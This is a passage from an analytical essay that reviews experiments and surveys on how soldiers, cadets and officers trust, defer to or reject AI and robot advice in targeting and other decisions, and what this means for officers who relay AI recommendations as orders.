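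If 258 of the 516 trials came with correct advice, the 229 cases of aversion would make up 89 per cent of those trials. Cadets are very unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often. In most of these cases they had probably already chosen the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed, which the study seems to have recorded as aversion.

The published figures for cadets and civilians are almost identical, but cadets may have been much more willing to accept correct advice, according to a rough correction for first answers that already matched it. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the real trials, 199 of their 258 first answers already matched the correct advice and 59 did not. They switched in 29 trials, so they would have refused correct advice in 30 of 59, or 51 per cent. Civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, and by the same calculation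 they would have refused correct advice in 304 of 382 trials, or 80 per cent.

This correction is only illustrative because the practice rounds had no time limit and first answers may have been worse in the real trials. If cadets were right at first only 60 per cent of the time, they refused correct advice about 72 per cent of the time, which is close to the civilian estimate. Until the first answers are published, the paper's conclusion that West Point training reduces over-reliance but does not make cadets more willing to accept good advice is uncertain. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

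The same problem affects the cases where the advice was wrong. A participant who had already chosen the wrong answer, and whose adviser agreed, appears to count as having correctly rejected bad advice. Under the practice-score assumption, cadets gave up a right answer in 20 of 199 cases (10 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 414 (35 per cent). Here the correction makes the cadets look better.

### Why the cadets did better

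The paper suggests that West Point's training in decision-making and AI helped, though it says it cannot prove this. The study did not compare cadets before and after training, or with soldiers who had none. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, and a person who can see that the tail doesn't match the AI's identification has less reason to defer to it. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a crude measure of skill.

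The two groups also answered in different years, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became widely used in between. The authors reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, which is fair, and that the average person still understands little about AI. But the cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background, against 0.25 for the civilians, and the authors concede that some of this difference comes from greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. In their earlier theory, such exposure affects how much people defer to AI. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the cadets from one selective academy.

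Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) gives training more weight as an explanation than the study supports. Horowitz told the same outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An army that staffs its target rooms with reservists after a few days of instruction could expect them to do worse than the cadets.

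The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was not (4.6 per cent), while the description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets switched at almost the same rate whether the adviser was an AI system (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent). These rates are about half those in the paper's summary table (14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians), and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

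*What is Human in Judgment?* interprets the cadets' response as good calibration, meaning that their trust matched the system's reliability. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. The cadets acted sensibly on what they had been told, but it didn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

This result is also relevant to what officers tell subordinates. The word "AI" barely changed what cadets did, but a sentence about testing nearly doubled how often they followed the advice. Other experiments, including some with Israeli personnel, test the label's effect more directly by changing only the named source.

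### Shooting or holding fire in Australia

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports two rounds of experiments in 2024 that gave cadets a decision closer to combat. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra, four of whom had combat experience. A 2023 pilot study had suggested that labels from AI software had some influence on moral decisions, and the new experiments controlled the conditions more tightly.

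Each participant played a gunner who operated a weapon by remote control to protect colleagues 500 metres away. In a series of 20-second clips, a stranger approached with a rifle or a camera, or walked past with a gun or a phone. The participant could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those of object-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and others had none.

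The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the first round's footage was so clear that nobody needed help, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with new participants. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no detectable effect. With the blurred clips, participants were right 72.2 per cent of the time with wrong labels, 69.4 per cent with right labels and 66.7 per cent with none. These differences are probably noise, since participants did best with wrong labels.

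Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss the same experiments in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. They suggest that people may prefer to rely on what they see themselves, even when they believe the software is probably right.

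Another explanation is that participants had little reason to use the labels. The briefing warned that labels could be wrong, and about half of them were. Many participants said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Ignoring such unreliable labels is good judgement, but it does not show what the same people would do with software that was right 95 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest a reliability of 80 per cent for future experiments.

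The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Participants made roughly 324 decisions with each kind of label across both rounds. If each decision is treated as independent, the difference between right and wrong labels has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. At West Point, wrong advice changed about 8 per cent of the cadets' answers, and an effect of that size could have gone unnoticed in Canberra.

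The results for people carrying a camera are the most troubling. When a person in military clothing had a wrong label, the researchers' model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if the person carried a rifle and 32 per cent if they carried a camera. The camera figure was 20 per cent in the blurred clips, so participants usually shot the person with the camera. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape, which seems plausible.

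Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants tended to hesitate before shooting, citing figures for the clear clips of 96 per cent correct for withholding fire and 69 per cent correct for shooting. The chart groups these figures by what participants decided, and read that way they suggest the opposite. Almost all decisions to hold fire were right, but nearly a third of the shots were at someone who posed no threat.

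A correct label could have helped most with the camera, but the published model estimates a single effect for labels across all the clips in a series, so any such benefit might have been hidden by clips in which the rifle was obvious. Designers would want to know whether labels help with the camera, because advice is most useful where people make mistakes on their own. Participants also remained very confident when they were wrong, even in the blurred clips, which would make them less likely to look for help.

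### When participants could not check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in a study of civilians, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, some marked as enemies and some as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot that had described itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with each answer at random.

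In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Those who changed their answers had initially rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not.

The robot's advice was as random as the advice in the aircraft task, so the quality of advice cannot explain the difference. The more likely reason is that the drone operators had only a fading memory to check the advice against. A West Point cadet in an easier trial could compare the tail with the guide, and the Australian gunner could look at the stranger's hands. The studies also differed in other ways. For example, the robot talked and told people it disagreed. This explanation is therefore an inference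 across studies that no single experiment has established.

In the chain of command, an analyst with photographs of a house is more like the cadet, while a commander who sees an address in a summary is more like the drone operator, with no picture to look at again and little reason for confidence. If the inference holds, people will defer more to AI the further they are from the evidence, and senior officers are often the furthest away. Holbrook and colleagues caution that they did not design the task to copy real military procedures.

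Advice can also change judgements that have no checkable answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma in which they chose, on a five-point scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

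After advice from the robot, 20 of 41 cadets changed their answers, and after advice from the human, 10 of 21 did, almost the same rate. But the human group was so small that the study could easily have missed a real gap of 20 percentage points. The study also had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just from a second look. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with recommendations about how many civilian deaths are acceptable, because an officer can in principle check whether a house contains rockets but cannot check in the same way how many deaths the rockets justify.

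### How far this answers the fear of rubber-stamping

The experiments weaken one fear about AI advice, that people in uniform will naturally believe whatever a machine tells them. West Point cadets switched to wrong advice about one time in twelve, and Australian cadets seem to have ignored their labels. The cadets had only seven or ten seconds per aircraft, less than the 20 seconds reported in the well-known testimony from Gaza. So a short review does not by itself make people rubber-stamp the advice, provided that the evidence is on the screen and they look at it.

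The aircraft task, however, requires participants to examine the evidence and commit to an answer before they see any advice, whereas an officer who rubber-stamps never forms an answer. The experiment can therefore measure whether people defer to advice after examining the evidence, but not whether they would have examined it if they had the choice. The old flight simulator experiment is closer to rubber-stamping, since its students could either read the instruments or rely on the computer.

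The design might work better as a safeguard than as a test of rubber-stamping. A target room could show analysts the photographs of a house and ask what they see before revealing the software's classification. Analysts would have to form their own view first, and the record would show how often they changed it after seeing the classification. The extra step would take time on every target, so a unit short of time would be tempted to drop it.

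The experiments also contained far more errors than a working system would. When half the advice is wrong, participants soon learn to be careful. An officer using a system with Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent has about a one in three chance of seeing no mistake in the first ten cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' 8.3 per cent could therefore be too low for the kind of system armies hope to buy, one that fails only occasionally.

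Participants also faced no penalty for rejecting the AI's advice. They had no quota, no queue of hundreds of cases and no superior demanding more targets, and saying no did not lengthen their shifts. Nor were they tired, since the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the whole Australian session lasted about half an hour. The Canberra researchers list the absence of fatigue and urgency among their study's limits.

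Rank was also missing from the West Point study. Each cadet answered alone, without a colonel who had already approved the target or a subordinate waiting for the order. In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directions or to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. The West Point study could not test the second kind, because cadets had a chance to act only when advice arrived.

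No participant in these experiments was ordered to trust the system, whereas superiors reportedly gave such orders for Lavender. *What is Human in Judgment?* recognises this risk and holds senior commanders responsible for it, rather than operator bias. It proposes testing such instructions in team-based laboratory experiments. A cadet who resists bad advice when free to do so might still comply when instructed to approve it.

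None of these studies tested serving officers whose job is to approve targets. Such officers know more than cadets, but they may have spent months with one system and learned to rely on it. The West Point researchers want to repeat their experiment with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers.

The nearest evidence on experienced professionals comes from pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. When the experimenters made pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, although careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Telling officers that they answer for a strike may therefore do little if they don't already feel accountable for it.

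When they explained their decisions, the pilots also tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there. An officer who approved a target without looking might later say, sincerely, that the photographs had shown rockets. Interviews and surveys would then make officers' checks look more thorough than they were.

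## Experiments that change only the named source

The West Point cadets followed an adviser about equally often whether the researchers called it an AI system or a human analyst, but they were only identifying aircraft. When Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky asked Israeli military personnel to decide on strikes, the participants trusted AI less than they trusted humans. This counts against the common assumption that people in the military defer to software. But it strengthens the worry about officers passing on AI recommendations as their own, because an officer who doesn't mention the software may be withholding the fact that would have made others hesitate.

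### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged possible strikes using a replica of the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for military targeting. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project's plan to show participants target intelligence from either AI or human analysts. The researchers thought people might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they knew that AI has limits and that it is unclear who is responsible for its errors.

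*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The gap between the groups disappeared when they gave participants more detailed information.

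The abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), states that explanations "reduce" algorithm aversion, whereas Shereshevsky writes that the extra detail eliminated the gap. Both can be true if the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A reader who commented on Schneier's post reports that the second experiment showed participants three points of source data for each strike. The same reader reports that approval was also higher among participants who were male, politically conservative or more vengeful towards the adversary.

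Shereshevsky's account gives the direction of the gap but not its size. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, half of them in the AI group, and each person made one decision, it would detect a fairly modest true gap of 9 percentage points about four times in five. A gap of 9 points and a gap of 40 would both count as algorithm aversion, but only the larger one would change most of what a headquarters approves. Shereshevsky calls the research a single study with clear limitations.

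### Why the gap grew with the expected harm

When more lives are at stake, people may favour human sources over software more strongly because their distrust of machines grows, but the same gap could appear if their distrust stayed constant. Suppose an officer believes that a human source is right 90 per cent of the time and the software 80 per cent. For a strike on an empty field, he wants to be at least 50 per cent sure, so he approves the target from either source. For a strike that would probably kill ten civilians, he wants to be 85 per cent sure, so he approves only the target from the human source, though his opinion of the software hasn't changed. If he wanted to be 95 per cent sure, he would refuse both, and the gap would close.

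Some participants may instead have objected to a machine having any part in civilian deaths, however accurate it was. The second experiment is some evidence against this, because a few more facts about the target should not reassure someone who objects on principle. But those facts might reassure someone who mainly wants to understand a strike well enough to answer for it, so the experiment is not conclusive.

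If participants doubted the system's accuracy, a good test record would raise approval, much as the West Point cadets followed advice more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. If they objected to the machine itself, a test record would change little, and an officer who wanted compliance would have a lasting motive not to mention the software in the order.

### What the absence of automation bias means

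People can trust software less than human analysts and still trust it too much. Suppose the software is right 70 per cent of the time, but participants treat it as right 80 per cent of the time and human analysts as right 90 per cent of the time. They would approve fewer of the strikes recommended by the software, but still rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. To rule out this kind of automation bias, researchers need to know how accurate the software is and see what people do when it is wrong, as the West Point study tried to do.

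A lower approval rate also does not show better judgement unless we know whether participants refused the software's bad targets or its good ones. Still, an officer who knows how reliable his intelligence staff are but has no such record for a new system could reasonably prefer the human source and treat "AI" as a reason for extra caution.

People do not always prefer human advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, gave people identical numerical advice and attributed it either to an algorithm or to other people. When participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, they moved about 45 per cent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and about 30 per cent if they thought it came from people. But professionals who made national security forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made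 them less accurate. Those professionals resemble the Israeli participants more than the ordinary volunteers do, although guessing weights is very different from approving strikes.

### Leaving the source out

If the word "system" lowers approval and the words "intelligence officer" raise it, then presenting a machine's recommendation as a person's should raise approval. The effect of an order that names no source is less clear, because it depends on what the reader assumes about the source.

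Suppose that personnel approve 80 per cent of strikes when they believe that human analysts found the target and 60 per cent when they believe that software did. If nobody suspects that software is involved, omitting its role raises approval of its targets from 60 to 80 per cent. If people think that three-quarters of all targets come from software, they might approve about 65 per cent of targets with no named source. Omitting the source then raises approval of the software's targets by only 5 points and lowers approval of the analysts' targets by 15, because readers now suspect those as well. Omission is therefore most effective where the use of AI is least known. In an army that advertises its AI target factory, as the Israeli military has, readers may already have less trust in any report that doesn't name its source.

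The experiments fit the position of a commander who receives a recommendation better than that of a crew. A commander may approve or refuse it, as could the people who received the unmarked reports that former Israeli officials described. A pilot receives a strike that someone has already approved. She can question it, but refusing an order is very different from declining to approve a proposal, and it can end a career. The commander's endorsement might also outweigh any doubts she has about where the target came from, or make her assume that someone had resolved them.

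The results complicate the argument about relayed recommendations. If the Israeli participants are typical, subordinates might hesitate on learning that a recommendation came from software, but officers, who already know this, would hesitate too and have reason to check it. The argument still holds if officers are under pressure that makes them approve recommendations they doubt, because the subordinates who might act on such doubts don't know that the source is software.

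### Distrust in an experiment and approval in a war

Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching, given the reports about Lavender. The reader quoted a passage from the paper that presents the reported 20-second approvals as a sign of strong trust in the system. That figure comes from one officer's account of checking that targets were male, so the contrast with the experiments is less sharp than the passage suggests.

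Participants who knew that academics would read their answers may still have wanted to appear careful about civilians. That wish could be stronger when an AI is involved, because rubber-stamping AI targets has become a familiar accusation. Participants in an experiment can also refuse a strike without a superior asking why.

The most important difference may be that the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine had been told to accept Lavender's markings. If they had no permission to act on distrust, it would not have shown up in their approvals. So the experiments may show what military personnel prefer rather than what they do under orders.

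Even if people can act on their distrust of AI, that may do little to offset a large increase in the number of targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. If officers approved 90 of the 100 targets found by people and only half of those found by the AI, they would still approve 9,125 targets instead of 90. He and Yuval Shany argue that the main danger may lie in this growth, even if every target is lawful, because armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone for lack of capacity.

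### What explanations do

The extra detail in the second experiment suggests that the label matters most to people who have no other evidence. An analyst who can see the intercepted call, the photograph and the informant's report has less need to know who put them together. A crew given only an address and an approval has to judge the order by its source, and can't do that if the order omits it.

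According to the abstract, the explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations, but a higher approval rate could also mean that explanations make people more compliant. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), civilians judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. If that also happens in targeting, a well-designed screen could remove the officers' aversion without helping them find errors.

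Some evidence from experienced users points the other way. The National Intelligence University (2023) reports a controlled study in which professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately when the AI agent's recommendations were more explainable. Even so, people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who did not consider themselves experts accepted the agent's suggestions about their screen settings more often when it presented them differently each time. Changing the presentation gives no further evidence that a suggestion is good, so an interface can raise acceptance for poor reasons.

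An explanation also covers only what the system includes. Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's post, says that when he worked with analysts the whole chain was human, and people could check information two or three times and rate its reliability. He argues that analysts today may see some of the inputs to a recommendation without knowing whether anything is missing. For example, a system might show three true facts that make a house look like a rocket store but omit that a family moved in last week. An officer who checked each fact carefully would still approve the wrong strike. This is one man's recollection and opinion, but the problem he describes exists whenever the system that makes a recommendation also writes the explanation.

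### Officers who admit to using AI

If an officer tells subordinates about the software, they may trust both him and the order less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, analysts, supervisors, subordinates, designers and others at work. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who said nothing. In one experiment, students trusted a professor about 16 per cent less when he disclosed using AI for grading.

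Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a perceived lack of legitimacy, meaning that people see the use of AI as a departure from how the work is supposed to be done. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect, and making it voluntary or compulsory made no difference. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. The effect was larger when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it.

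That creates an incentive to stay quiet when exposure is unlikely. Suppose an officer loses one unit of trust by admitting the use of AI and two by being exposed. An officer who stays quiet then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. A professor's students might well recognise machine-written comments, but a crew is unlikely to discover that software nominated its target, particularly if that information disappeared before the order was written. The officer's chance of exposure may therefore be close to zero.

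The legitimacy explanation gives a reason to expect a weaker effect in armed forces. Students may think a professor should read their essays himself. Soldiers know that a commander does not personally find targets, and where doctrine provides for decision-support software, using it is part of the job. They might therefore object more to a commander who did not check the software's output than to one who used it. The experiments did not involve an order or a strike, and trust in a superior is only one reason soldiers obey.

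### When a person endorses advice that others know came from a machine

Doctors offer the closest parallel to an officer who adopts a recommendation and says where it came from. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013), participants read descriptions of physicians making a diagnosis. They rated a physician who decided alone more highly than one who used a computerised aid, but no more highly than one who asked an expert colleague.

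This bears on the objection that commanders have always issued their staff's work as their own. At least in medicine, people seem to treat a colleague's help as normal and a computer's help as a sign of weakness, even when the doctor makes the final decision. If soldiers reacted the same way, a commander would have little reason to hide a captain's suggestion and some reason to hide the software's.

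A doctor's endorsement can make machine advice acceptable. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. About 40 per cent signed up when a doctor was to perform it, and about 26 per cent when a computer was. In a later experiment, resistance to the AI disappeared when it only supported a human provider who made the decision.

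The results differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. People can think slightly less of a doctor who consults a computer and still take the treatment. A crew might likewise think less of a commander who openly relied on software and still fly the mission. If so, disclosure would lower the officer's standing somewhat without producing more refusals. That would weaken both the case for concealing the source and the hope that revealing it would be a safeguard.

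Patients and crews also face different risks. A patient who refuses good advice may suffer for it, whereas a wrongly approved strike harms the people in the house. Crews could therefore be less demanding than patients, or more demanding if their members care about killing the wrong person, and medical experiments cannot show which.

### Obeying a machine directly

Telling people that an order came from software could affect whether they follow it, because people may obey machines less readily than superiors. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand, a deliberately tedious task, for up to 80 minutes. Volunteers could leave at any time, but when they tried to, a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. With the human experimenter, 12 of 14 (86 per cent) stayed to the end, compared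 with 6 of 13 (46 per cent) with the robot.

The gap suggests that a machine has less authority than a person, but the groups were tiny. If three more people had stayed with the robot, its figure would have been 69 per cent. Nearly half obeyed a small plastic robot that had no power over them, which is at least as interesting as the gap.

Later work found no gap. *Obedience to Robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) repeated a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give another person what they believe are increasingly strong electric shocks. Ninety per cent of participants pressed all ten buttons, whether the experimenter was a human or a humanoid robot. Because almost everyone obeyed in both groups, there was little room for a difference to appear. The authority may also have come from the laboratory, since participants knew that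 human researchers had put the robot there.

People sometimes obey a machine even after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led 26 people to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. A fire alarm then went off and smoke filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot's directions, although they could have left by the door they had come in through.

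These people knew that a machine was directing them, and some had just watched it fail. They behaved more like the Patriot crews than the Israeli participants, perhaps because of the urgency. A person in a smoky corridor has to act at once, and following the robot is the easiest thing to do, whereas the Israeli participants could decline a strike and leave things as they were. A crew under time pressure might therefore follow an order it knew came from software, but question it if there were an hour to spare.

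In all three robot experiments the machine gave the instructions itself, whereas a relayed recommendation comes with an officer's authority, even if the officer names the software. The 40-point gap in the file-renaming experiment, which compares a human with a robot, therefore can't show how many soldiers would stop obeying their commander if they learned that an order was based on a machine's advice.

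## Surveys of troops on AI and on refusing orders

If an officer doesn't mention that an order came from AI, the omission matters only for subordinates who would otherwise have asked a question, looked harder at the target or refused. Researchers have surveyed American troops about when they would refuse an order, and officers and cadets about how much they trust military AI. These surveys give some idea of how many such subordinates there are.

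### The 2025 poll on unlawful orders

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US troops between 13 and 30 June 2025. Its researchers described the results in The Conversation (2025) but did not explain there how they recruited the troops, so the figures may not represent the whole US military. The timing may also have affected the answers. President Trump had recently sent troops to Los Angeles in response to protests over immigration arrests, and several respondents mentioned American politics.

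UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80 per cent of the troops surveyed understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. That is exactly the share left after subtracting the 9 per cent who said they would "obey any order", the 9 per cent who didn't know and the 2 per cent who had no comment. This seems a generous way to count, but most of the troops did show some understanding when they described unlawful orders in their own words. About 25 per cent wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 8 per cent mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40 per cent gave examples, most often harming civilians.

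Fewer would refuse particular orders. Between a third and a half were willing to disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), an unsigned summary of the lab's report, says 45 per cent thought shooting unarmed civilians so obviously unlawful that they would have no choice but to disobey. The shares were 37 per cent for torturing prisoners and 35 per cent for firebombing a city. If respondents ticked acts on a list, some may have skipped items they would have condemned in a separate question, so these shares could be too low.

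Even so, the questions made refusal easier than it would be in practice, because respondents were told that the victims were unarmed civilians. If the software picks the wrong house and the order describes it as a rocket store, the pilot isn't told that. The duty to disobey covers only clearly unlawful orders, and hers looks lawful. I expect far fewer than 45 per cent of crews would refuse it.

### What a reminder changes

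When the researchers reminded troops that shooting civilians violates international law, the share willing to disobey rose by 8 percentage points. The order of the questions had a larger effect. Of the troops who went straight to a question about dropping a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent said they would obey, compared with 56 per cent of those who had first commented on the duty to disobey unlawful orders.

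If the lab split its sample evenly for each comparison, differences of up to about 7 points could easily arise by chance. The 13-point drop is well outside that range, but the 8-point rise is only just outside it.

The share who did not say they would obey the nuclear order rose from 31 to 44 per cent, although the order was the same. Some troops may have thought harder about it. Others may just have wanted to be consistent, having written a moment earlier that soldiers must refuse unlawful orders. Either way, their answers depended partly on what the researchers had prompted them to consider.

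The poll's prompts concerned law and morality, and mentioning software raises neither directly. Learning that software had proposed a target might lead a crew to ask whether anyone had checked it, or they might treat it as a routine detail of the briefing. If it prompted them as strongly as the poll's questions did, an officer's silence about the software could prevent a good share of refusals. A commander who wanted crews to think could also remind them of their duty to question a doubtful target without mentioning software.

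The effect of a message may depend on who gives it. *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* reports an experiment on how US service members respond to an anti-democratic president. A pro-democracy message from members of both parties in Congress made participants more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but one from military leaders had no effect on their views. Service members may already expect their leaders to endorse democracy, so they may learn little from such a message. A commander's routine reminder to question AI could fail for a similar reason.

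Training might have a more lasting effect than a reminder. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke), a US Army War College podcast, the philosopher Adam Henschke compares learning to question AI commands with learning the laws of war, which he assumes many soldiers once thought impossible to teach. Rob Sparrow, also a philosopher, points to the airline industry, which trains people to consider that their instruments may be wrong. He warns that such training fails if people lose the skills they need to check the information. A pilot who has always received her targets from software may be willing to question one but not know how to check it.

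Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* reports a survey of war-college officers with about 20 years of service. Just over 87 per cent believed that strategic military officers can, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful order from civilian leaders that is immoral or unwise. That goes well beyond the duty to refuse unlawful orders. But the question was about senior officers disobeying civilian leaders, and the same officers might be much less tolerant of a captain who disobeyed them on the same grounds.

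### Which features raised officers' trust in AI

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people descriptions that differ at random in several features at once, then estimate how much each feature matters on average. Lushenko ran one in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are candidates to become generals and admirals, and reports it in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, he puts the sample at nearly 100 officers. He calls it a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

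Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. The scenarios varied the type of platform, its purpose, its precision and the degree of human control. They also varied the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation that applied and which other country used the technology. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives some of his estimates, with the equivalent change on the original scale.

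| Change in the scenario | Change in trust (0 to 1) | Equivalent in points (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
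| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Officers' trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. They also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. Full autonomy reduced trust especially when the technology carried out strikes. One officer wanted a strike system with no accountable human to be more than 95 per cent accurate, and Lavender's reported accuracy was below that.

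Civilian casualties affected trust over three times as much as autonomy did. At the highest casualty level, average trust fell to 0.47, just below the midpoint of the scale. The platform made no clear difference, and neither did knowing whether an adversary or an ally also used the technology.

These results suggest that an officer might not need to hide the software, because giving an order implies that a human was in control, and human control raised trust. If crews share the War College officers' attitudes, an officer who told them "the software found this house, and I checked it against two photographs" might lose very little trust. An officer who had checked nothing could not honestly say this, and would have more to gain from not mentioning the software.

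However, the experiment has no scenario in which human staff did the same job, so unlike the Israeli experiments, it cannot show whether officers trusted AI less than people. Lushenko also defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, which leaves out whether its use is legitimate. An officer could trust a system completely in this sense and still think it should have no part in choosing whom to kill.

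It is also unclear what kind of AI the officers had in mind. Lushenko presents the results as evidence on strategic decision-making, but the scenarios described a technology the Army used in a war. His Modern War Institute article treats the same survey as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. He argues that attitudes probably carry over between the two settings, and suggests anyone who disagrees could rerun the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. None of the scenarios described anything like an officer turning an AI recommendation into an order.

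### Officers who support what they distrust

Lushenko came closer to the idea of orders from a machine in a separate experiment at the same two colleges that month, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). The paper describes four kinds of AI-enabled warfare, which differ in whether the AI supports battlefield or strategic decisions and in whether humans or machines have oversight. Lushenko calls one of them "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because machines control humans in battlefield combat. Officers read about one of the four kinds, or a baseline version that specified neither feature, and rated their trust and support.

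Trust fell from the baseline by 18.8 per cent when machines oversaw strategic decisions and by 10.5 per cent when humans did. Officers supported minotaur warfare more than any other kind but did not trust it to the same degree. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their preferences.

If that is right, distrust among senior officers does little to protect against rubber-stamping. An officer who doubts the software but believes the army needs it to outpace an enemy might pass on its recommendations anyway. But the evidence is weak. If about 100 officers took part, as in the conjoint experiment, each of the five groups had only about 20 people, and chance could easily produce differences of half a point on the five-point scale. The evidence for a gap between trust and support is a little stronger because each officer rated both.

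### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers across the United States. The cadets trusted AI-enabled technology more than the War College officers did. They were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, which misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Lushenko says this was not misplaced optimism, and the cadets do seem to have deliberately traded accuracy for success, though they have probably never had to live with the results of such a trade.

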